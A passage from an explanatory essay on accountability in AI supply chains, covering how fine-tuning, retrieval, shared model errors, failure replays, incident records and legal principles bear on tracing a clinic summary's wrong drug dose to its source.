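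They state formally that different sets of components can produce exactly the same final behaviour. For example, suppose A's model multiplies a number by 2 and C's adaptation multiplies the result by 3. A customer who sees only that 1 becomes 6 can't tell this from a chain in which A multiplies by 3 and C by 2. This makes it harder to find the cause of an error, and it means C can't change one inherited property and count on the others staying the same.

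Hopkins and colleagues prove a theorem about one such case, in which the upstream company has made its model fair in some respect and the downstream company wants something else. Suppose A's model scores how urgently each patient needs a follow-up visit. A has trained it so that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the score hardly depends on age. C wants age to count, because older patients often need closer attention. C also wants the score not to depend on how far a patient lives from the clinic.

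The theorem represents the base model as a weighted sum of features φ₁, …, φₙ, which are quantities that the model computes from its input x:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

Fine-tuning keeps the features and replaces the weights w with new weights r:

g(x) = r₁φ₁(x) + … + rₙφₙ(x).

Let ε be the steepest rate at which the average score of A's model changes with age, for patients with the same diagnosis, and let ε′ be the same quantity for C's model. Let η be the steepest rate at which the average score of C's model changes with distance. Then

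(ε′ / ε) × K₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × K₂,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights. K₁ depends on A's weights and features. K₂ depends on the features and the relative sizes of C's weights, but not on their overall size.

C can undo A's choice, since nothing prevents it from making ε′ large. But this increases the left-hand side, which forces the weights to be larger, and the right-hand side must grow too. If K₁ and K₂ stay the same, doubling ε′ doubles the smallest η that C can achieve. The score then depends more on distance, which C wanted to avoid. A smaller ε, which is a stricter choice by A, raises this minimum η further.

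All this assumes that fine-tuning is linear on the base model's features, so that C can reweight the features of A's model but not change them. Ordinary fine-tuning often changes the features too, which gives C more freedom, so the actual downside may be smaller than the theorem implies.

To see whether a similar cost appears in practice, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The background, land or water, served as the sensitive attribute. The researchers penalized unfairness when training both the base models and the fine-tuned ones, and varied the penalty's strength and the definition of fairness. The stronger the upstream penalty, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The definition used upstream also mattered more than the one used downstream.

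The experiment used small classifiers trained on one set of bird pictures, so it is only suggestive for language models. It also does not count against fairness as a goal, because Hopkins and colleagues expect other upstream decisions, including a decision to ignore fairness, to leave similar traces.

### Hazards that arise from a combination

The hazards discussed so far, or at least their sources, could each be found in a single component. Neumann and Singh are more concerned with what they call the cascade, the combined effect of components acting on one another's inputs and outputs along the chain. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its employees.

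An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. The system looks up their recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and sends everything to an outside service that detects mental-health crises. The service returns a positive result, which triggers a crisis plan. The plan and the messages go to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply meant for someone in crisis. The employee's passing remark is now a high-priority case with a formal report.

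Each component may have done more or less what its maker intended. The database found relevant messages, the detector may have been set to err on the side of caution, and the language model responded to the case it received. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem. Testing the whole chatbot might, but it would not show which step to change. Components can also reduce one another's effects, for example if the system asks the employee a question before it opens a case.

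The chatbot is a thought experiment, and Neumann and Singh's case for studying cascades is conceptual. They explain how harmless-looking steps could add up to harm, but give no evidence of how often this happens.

Experiments with retrieval come closer to measuring a cascade, although one with only two components, a model and some documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions on its own, and to 7.9% when it also received documents that a classifier had judged safe. With retrieval, 81.8% of its unsafe answers drew on safe documents, so a company could not have removed the hazard just by filtering its collection.

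A later study only partly confirms this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) point out in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that the earlier work did not control the content of the retrieved documents. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions, supplying either no documents, Wikipedia articles containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or articles on unrelated harmless subjects.

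All five models were most harmful when an article contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with such an article. Articles that only shared the topic had no consistent effect. Compared with having no documents, they made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful and one other model slightly more harmful, while the other three, including Llama, were about as harmful or less so. Unrelated articles made every model safer, so input length alone cannot explain the results. Some of the documents treated as safe in the earlier study may have contained useful answers.

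For a clinic, a wrong answer to an ordinary question matters more than a harmful request. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Clinicians had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm or delay. The models chose such an answer in 12.0% of cases when given no documents, and in 2.6% when given a short explanation from a clinician. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation raised the rate to 3.5%, while accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 92.5%.

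The explanations supported the right answer, and their writers knew it, so no real search could be expected to do as well. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology website reduced the dangerous errors only to 9.6%. Still, how Wind and colleagues set up the system accounted for 45% of the variation in these errors, and the model family for 8%. A clinic that asks only which model its software uses would overlook the larger influence.

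### When many deployers fail together

If several hospitals use the same model, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another of them may get the same mistake twice. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm or very similar ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021.

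Suppose two hospitals each use software that gets 1% of cases wrong. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same case once in 10,000. If the hospitals share a model that always gives the same answer, both will be wrong once in 100. The total number of errors is the same either way, but with the shared model they fall on the same patients.

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so using a variety of them may not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even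 when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Newer models share many errors too. *FinGREAT* (2026) compares how well 44 models classify 483 passages of financial text. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate, and of the 43 passages that at least one of them misclassified, 27 were misclassified by both. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on only two or three passages. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

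In medicine, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven commercial systems 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. The doctors chose cases with a feature likely to mislead a system, so these numbers do not measure how often such systems fail in daily practice. On average, a pair of systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, a fairly modest increase over the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

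Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. But sensible employers would agree to some extent about who is qualified, so the models can't account for the whole difference.

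The same problem affects most measurements of monoculture, because models may fail the same question simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both of Kim and colleagues' question sets, using a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

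That does not settle the matter, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a misconception they all share makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. Whether the case was intrinsically difficult makes no difference to the patient with the wrong dose, but it matters to a clinic thinking of changing suppliers, because another model will not help much with a case that is hard for all of them.

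### One good model or several

Variety has a cost if the additional models are worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two influences. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

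The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the addition due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge whether statements were true. With one way of reading the verdicts from the models' internal numbers, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Putting these correlations into the formula, with error rates chosen for illustration, gives:

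| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Using models from different families reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving the error rate of models from the same family reduces them to 2.0%. In the actual results of Gorbett and colleagues, mixing families also helped only slightly. Pairs from the same family both accepted a false statement in 9.8% of cases, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. When the verdicts were read another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

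Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but replacing copies with different models seems to add the equivalent of less than one independent model.

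A single strong model may therefore do better than a group. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 companies and research groups and similarly found that combining them rarely improved on the best one, unless something in the question indicated which model to trust. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those.

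This supports a reasonable defence of monoculture. A may have more money and staff to find faults than ten small developers, and each repair can benefit every customer. The economic theory is more mixed. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants find a suitable match but make the outcome more uncertain for those already at high risk.

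The average error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose a country's clinics produce 100,000 summaries a day. They would get 1,000 errors a day if they all used one model that gets 1% wrong, and 3,000 if they split the work equally among ten models that each get 3% wrong. If a bad update then raised one model's error rate to 20% for a day, there would be 20,000 errors that day with the single model and 4,700 with the ten. The single model could still cause fewer errors over the year, but on its bad day every clinic would have the same problem. With ten models, most clinics would be working as usual, and their records might help reveal that something had gone wrong elsewhere.

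## Tracing a failure to its source

Clinic E has a summary that lists 50 milligrams and a recording in which the doctor says 5. Asking where the error came from can mean asking which component produced the wrong number, which change would have prevented it, or whose fault it was. The answers may point to different companies. Suppose two problems combined, as in the earlier example: D's software shortened a long transcript and dropped the sentence with the dose, and C's prompt made the model take a dose from the dosing sheet instead. A's model produced the number, but a change by either C or D would have prevented it. E may even be at fault, if D had warned it not to use the software for visits longer than an hour.

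### Cause, prevention and blame

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses simple equations to keep these questions apart. In one of his examples, the wood in a forest is so wet that a fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The clinic's error has the same form:

W = min(S, P).

S is 1 if D's software dropped the sentence, P is 1 if C's prompt tells the model to fill in missing doses, and W is 1 if the summary is wrong. Each is otherwise 0. Setting either S or P to 0 makes W equal 0. The error therefore required both D's shortening and C's prompt, so C and D gain nothing by arguing about which was the real cause.

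Sometimes either of two faults would be enough to cause an error. Suppose the dosing sheet is wrong and A's model also tends to add a zero. Correcting only one of these leaves the summary wrong, so neither would count as a cause if a cause had to be something without which the error would not have happened. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, instead gives each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. N is 0 for D's shortening and C's prompt, so each gets 1, and N is 1 for the wrong sheet and the extra zero, so each gets 1/2.

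The numbers for C and D add up to 2, so they can't be read as shares of a bill. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values for steps that interact. This method from game theory divides a fixed total among the contributors. It would give each factor one half in both of the clinic's cases, so the result wouldn't show whether a single repair would have been enough. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

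Blame also depends on what a company knew. Halpern defines it as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. In his example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman alone caused the death, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if C could reasonably have estimated a 10% chance that D shortens transcripts, C's degree of blame is 0.1. If D had told C about the shortening, C's degree of blame would be 1. Counting only what C actually knew would reward it for not asking, which is a good reason to include what it ought to have known.

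Some engineers define the source of a failure partly by what each component was supposed to do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to the point at which it became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they treat that component as the source. By this rule, if C had added a program to compare doses with the transcript and it missed the 50, the program would be the source. A doctor who had to check the summary and signed it without noticing the mistake would presumably be the source too. The rule may help engineers decide what to fix, but it doesn't show who made the original mistake.

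### Running the request again

The records of a failed request may suggest a cause, but they cannot show whether it produced the failure or merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that establishing the cause requires a replay, in which an engineer restores the system to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets it run again.

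Replays often reveal several ways to prevent the same failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failed runs by AI agents in a simulated online shop and asked 13 models to replace one action in each. The original agent then continued five times from that point. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a proper email about compensation. When a model supplied the email at step 43, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its own action. Replacing the agent's action at step 34 with a lookup of a particular order also raised the number of successes, from none to three of five.

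The comparison with the agent's own action matters because a rerun can succeed by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. So if C replaces the dosing sheet and the dose comes out right, this could be luck. C needs to repeat the request several times with each sheet, old and new.

A replay can also change how likely each component is to be at fault without identifying the source for certain. Suppose C believes there is a 50% chance that the fault lies in A's base model, a 30% chance that it lies in retrieval and a 20% chance that it lies in B's hosting. The summary can't help C distinguish between them, because the wrong dose looks the same in each case. C runs a trusted copy of the base model alone, with the transcript but no documents. If the base model is at fault, the error has an 80% chance of reappearing.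 It could also reappear by chance, with a probability of 10% if retrieval is at fault and 20% if hosting is.

Bayes's rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result and then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%:

| Where the fault lies | Before the replay | Chance that the error reappears | Product | If it reappears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
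| Base model | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 85% | 19% |
| Retrieval | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% | 51% |
| Hosting | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 9% | 30% |

If the error reappears, A's model is the most likely source. If it doesn't, C should check its own documents next. Neither result proves where the error came from.

A might also start from different probabilities, such as 20% for its own model, 50% for retrieval and 30% for hosting. The same reappearance would then raise the model's share to only 59%. C and A could narrow the gap with more replays, or by planting known faults in a test system and measuring how often each one reproduces the error. The table also assumes that exactly one of the three components is at fault. If the error needed both D's shortening and C's prompt, the calculation would still divide 100% among three single-component explanations, all of them wrong.

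### What a replay requires

To replay the whole request, someone has to reconstruct what every component received and how it was set up at the time. In the clinic's chain, the necessary pieces are probably scattered like this:

| What the replay needs | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|
| The recording of the visit | E |
| The transcript before and after shortening | D |
| The system prompt and the retrieved documents, as they were that day | C |
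| The exact version of the fine-tuned model | C, or B on its behalf |
| The base model's weights and history of changes | A |
| The numerical precision, serving software and random settings | B |
| The model's reply, and any later edits to it | B, C and D |
| Permission to use the patient's data for the test | E |

Some of this may no longer exist. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), notes that businesses often record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, prompt, documents or settings behind a particular result. If C corrected the fault last week by overwriting the outdated dosing sheet, it may also have destroyed the evidence.

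Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing information matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component and the step responsible for each failure. The researchers then gave a language-model agent the correct answer to each task and asked it to find the same component and step. With only the outputs of each step, it found the right component in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When it also had the inputs, prompts and system descriptions, it found the right component in 66% and the right step in 30%. When it could also re-run the system, it found the right step in 33%.

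The gain from fuller records is large, though the diagnosing models were from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better. The task is also hard for people. Agreement between the experts' first judgements was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Records that look complete can still produce a misleading replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which a tool failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

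The test showed that C can't validate a replay just by repeating it. It used no language model, and the final outcome was the same in every run, so it is not evidence that such differences would change a dose. An exact replay may be impossible if the model runs on someone else's computers. C would then have to compare how often the error appears over many attempts, with and without the suspected fault.

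### Explanations passed from company to company

If the companies will not share access, each could instead explain its own component to the next company. Hopkins and colleagues' first theorem is about how this affects accuracy. An explanation here is a list of numbers that measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Each company estimates these numbers for its own model, then uses the chain rule from calculus to combine them with its supplier's explanation.

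For example, suppose each model in a chain of three companies doubles any small change it receives. A change at the start then becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large. If each company overestimates its model's effect by 10%, the combined explanation gives 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 10.6, which is 33% too high.

The theorem covers a line of d companies. Let e be the average squared error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream. The average squared error in the last company's explanation is then at most

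C^(d − 1) × e + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d − 2)),

where C and K are constants that depend on how noisy the estimates are and on the sizes of the models' true effects. Hopkins and colleagues describe this as exponential growth with the length of the chain, but the bound explodes only if C is greater than 1. With e and K both set to 1, it takes these values:

| Value of C | 2 companies | 5 companies | 10 companies |
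|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 31 | 1,023 |

The bound limits how large the error can be, so the error in a typical chain may be smaller. The proof also assumes smooth models and estimation errors that average out to zero. The second assumption seems optimistic after an accident, when a supplier has an obvious reason to err in its own favour.

Hopkins and colleagues then simulated supply chains of different depths and widths, where width is the number of suppliers each model has. They ran 50 trials and explained the results for 100 inputs in each. As the chains got deeper or wider, the combined explanations pointed further away from those computed directly, with access to the whole system. They also became less useful to people seeking a different decision, who had to change more about their situation if they followed the combined explanation instead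 of the direct one.

The models were small three-layer networks with artificial data, not language models. A clinic's suppliers would also send sentences rather than lists of slopes, so neither the theorem nor the simulation predicts how badly their explanations would go wrong. It is still plausible that C would learn more by testing A's model directly than by receiving A's account through B. Hopkins and colleagues note that this can take hundreds or thousands of queries for a single explanation, which may be too many to run routinely.

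### Three faults behind Claude's bad answers

A real investigation shows how difficult tracing can be even for a company with access to most of the system. Anthropic develops the Claude models and runs them on its own service, and customers can also reach them through Amazon and Google. In August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping faults:

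| Fault | Start | Symptoms | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug, exposed by new code for choosing words | 25–26 August | Inconsistent answers, confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | 4 September |

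The misdirected requests at first made up 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic would have prevented that peak if it had either corrected the original fault or not made the change. The compiler bug also had more than one cause. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed that fix because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

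Anthropic did not start investigating until late August because early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there anyway.

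Customers could see much less. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes the first public notice, which reported 56.5 hours of lower quality for Opus 4.1. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a later notice in *Anthropic status*. It dated the Sonnet 4 fault back to 5 August and described the affected requests as "a small percentage". On 17 September, Anthropic's status page linked to the full account on the company's engineering blog. A company like C would have waited about five weeks for the dates and still wouldn't have known which of its summaries to recheck. If it had rerun the request behind a bad summary after the repair, it might have got the right dose and wrongly cleared the host.

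The effects of the faults also varied widely by host. On Amazon's service, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18%, and the other two faults didn't affect Amazon's or Google's customers. Comparing the same model on two hosts might therefore have given C an early clue.

In April 2026, a second investigation traced complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to three changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model service was unaffected, but the company had lowered a default reasoning setting, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and added a prompt asking for shorter answers. The prompt had passed weeks of internal tests, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop. Finding and confirming the deletion bug took over a week.

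This time, some of the evidence came from a customer's own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. Her records could show that Claude's behaviour had changed, but not which of Anthropic's changes was responsible. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

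Both accounts come from the company whose systems failed, which is a reason for some caution. They also describe an unusually favourable case, since one company controlled the model, most of the hosting and, in 2026, the product. The clinic would need four suppliers to cooperate. Outages are easier to trace than wrong answers, because ordinary logs show failed requests but record a request that returns the wrong dose as successful. When GitLab, a software company, had slow and failed AI requests in one region in February 2026, its *Apdex SLO violation for inference_anthropic in asia-northeast1* (2026) attributed them to intermittent problems at Anthropic.

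### What incident databases record

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly news stories. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). For each incident, it gives a date, a description, the parties harmed, and the alleged developers and deployers (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

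These fields could record the clinic's error only roughly. A, C and D might all be listed as developers, without showing who did what. There is no obvious field for B, the model version, the prompt or the dosing sheet. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compares the database with a similar one called AIAAIC and finds that neither has the structured fields needed to analyse causes. A written description may mention a supplier, but contributors have no reason to include one, so researchers can't reliably count the incidents that involve suppliers.

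Coverage in AI incident databases is uneven too. Seven contributors supplied more than 70% of the AI Incident Database's incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor picks up stories about general patterns as well as single events. A wrong dose that a nurse notices in time would probably never reach either database. The databases can therefore show that certain kinds of harm occur, but a low count for upstream suppliers is not evidence that suppliers rarely contribute to harm.

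### Shared records and repair

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that incident reports contain basic information about the event. Developers and deployers would retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. The proposal draws on safety-critical fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes running from an organisation's practices to the final mistake.

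Even with better records, investigators could not always trace a failure to a single setting. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question. The developer's choices about what the model should answer, the model's tendency to invent facts and the decision to use it for health advice all contributed, but none can be traced to one parameter. The paper attributes the difficulty to missing evidence rather than to an inadequate concept of cause. That seems right for much of the clinic's problem, although the compiler bug shows that good access doesn't guarantee an answer.

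*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that scores each party's responsibility for each harm from 0 to 1. Causal evidence would support the scores if the records were complete. When they aren't, the method can still fill in the table from a list of the parties involved, so readers could mistake a guess for a measurement.

The strongest objection to shared logs is privacy. If B, C and D each kept the text of every visit for a year, an attacker could steal patients' records from three more places. Short retention periods reduce that danger, but a clinic may not discover an error until months later, when the logs have been deleted. Shared logs could also expose companies' secrets. C's prompt and documents may be most of what distinguishes its product, and details of B's servers could help an attacker.

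One compromise would be to give each request a number that every company stores with its own records. The records would stay separate until an incident, when an independent investigator with a duty of confidentiality could join them. E could also reproduce the error without exposing a patient by recording an invented visit with the same drug, length and wording. An invented visit wouldn't reproduce a fault that depends on the original details or has since disappeared, so the companies would still need to preserve their settings.

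The parties can act before they have fully traced a failure. In their paper on redress, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish recourse, which stops a harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention. E could stop using the summaries for prescriptions today and correct the patient's record. C could add a program within days that compares doses with the full transcript, even if the underlying flaw is in A's model and A needs months to remove it. But C's program protects only C's customers, and other vendors that build on the same model will keep producing the error until someone traces it to A.

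## Principles for deciding who should bear a risk

Even a perfect trace may not settle who should answer for an error. If it shows that D's shortening and C's prompt together produced the 50 milligrams, C and D can each reply that their own component worked as designed, A that its model followed instructions, and E that it had no means of inspecting the product it bought. All four may be right even though the patient got the wrong dose.

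The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", according to *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education. When harm results from many people's decisions, searching for one culprit can hide the underlying problem and make a scapegoat of whoever is nearest. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* names her among the writers who care less about liability (who must pay compensation) than about answerability (who must account for what happened). An insurer could pay for the patient's illness without anyone having to explain the error or prevent the next one.

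The literature review *No One to Blame* (2026) describes 20 ways accountability for AI can fail, including gaps between the organisations in a supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. This also harms the companies, because a fault that began elsewhere in the chain can still damage their reputations.

### How engineers see their own part

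For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 people who build AI systems what harm their work might do and whose job it was to prevent it. They found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. The sample covered four continents and included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Most of the semi-structured interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers wrote a memo after each one and met weekly to discuss themes.

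Most participants agreed that AI could cause harm, but they usually assigned the duty to prevent it to someone else in the supply chain. One engineer, who worked far upstream, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment. A customer's pipe might become a gun barrel, but he didn't know how to stop that, "because I didn't make the gun". Another, who had assembled translation demos from existing parts, disclaimed full responsibility for the software he had built on, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead closer to the users, whose company made virtual-reality products for defence clients, worried about flaws that might embarrass the company but was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

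Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is sensible for ordinary software, but if Hopkins and colleagues are right that AI components blend together, the engineers are dividing responsibility along boundaries that don't exist in the finished product. C's engineers could do everything their module requires without ever asking whether D shortens transcripts.

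The division also affects documentation. Some teams had contractors write model cards, and one participant said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. A card written this way may pass internal approval but give the next company little information.

Participants sometimes acted on harms outside their own module. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. Another let a project to track garment workers lapse after an engineer watched the client's videos of the workers' 15-hour days. These cases suggest that "we can't control what customers do" is partly a habit of thought, since making misuse harder is a form of control.

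The study shows how engineers reason, but not how common each view is. All but one of the participants were men, the researchers recruited many through personal contacts, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. Widder and Nafus suggest several remedies. Companies could keep modular development but each add what they know to a shared model card, or customers could routinely question suppliers and write the answers into contracts. The most radical proposal is to abandon modular development and build software together with the people it will affect. For a small clinic, questions backed by a contract seem the most realistic.

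### Five principles and one wrong dose

If engineers tend to place responsibility elsewhere, someone has to assign it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Economists add a fifth, which assigns the risk to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. To see whether all five principles point to the same party, suppose that A's model occasionally adds a zero when it copies a number from a long transcript.

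The principle of control gives the greatest duty to whoever has the most power over how the AI works. Only A can change the base model's weights, so the duty falls on A. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this principle to each layer, making a company answerable only for the layers it controls, even if it owns the finished system. This would protect E from blame for A's weights. It helps less when C's prompt and D's shortening cause an error together, because the fault then lies in neither layer alone. A company can also give up control. Teichmann notes that EU law relaxes some duties for developers that release their weights, since they can no longer supervise how others use the model. That is reasonable, but it lets a developer lighten its duties by releasing the weights, which makes the model harder to correct.

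Foreseeability suggests that C should bear the risk, because A can anticipate that a language model will sometimes miscopy a number, but C knows that the number will be a dose. E can foresee a different risk, that busy doctors will trust the summary too much. The rule has to cover what a company should have known, as Halpern's account of blame does. Even that may not be enough, because *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by Selbst that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained.

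Under the benefit principle, which resembles the polluter-pays rule, those who gain from the AI should bear a matching share of its costs. Everyone in the clinic's chain gains, since A, B, C and D earn money from each summary and E saves its doctors' time. The principle therefore gives a fair reason to make all of them contribute to compensation. It is a poor guide to who should fix the model, however, because B may earn more from a summary than A does yet be unable to prevent the extra zero.

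Capability means having the expertise, money and technical access to address the hazard. A has the researchers and computers to retrain the model, and C can write a program that compares doses with the transcript. Teichmann supports lighter duties for small companies, which they may need to survive. However, a tenfold overdose is just as dangerous when the vendor has six employees. A company might also be unable to test its product only because it chose not to hire anyone who could.

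The fifth principle comes from the economics of accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from Shavell's work of 1987: liability should rest with the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. For one vendor's customers, that is probably C, whose comparison program would take days to write. The answers change again if the error comes from a combination of components:

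| Principle | A's model adds a zero | D drops the dose and C's prompt fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A | C and D, each for half of the fault |
| Foreseeability | C, which knows the numbers are doses | Whichever of C and D knew, or should have asked, what the other did |
| Benefit | All five companies | All five companies |
| Capability | A or C | C or D |
| Cheapest prevention | Probably C, for its own customers | Probably C, by deleting one instruction |

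Teichmann argues that the principles work together, so that no company is given a task it cannot do and none can evade responsibility by blaming another. That is true when one company has the control, the knowledge and the means. In unclear cases, he would ask who controls the relevant part of the model and can fix it. For the extra zero, that is A, but C can provide the cheapest remedy for one vendor's customers. Choosing between A and C requires some estimate of the costs.

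### Comparing the costs of prevention

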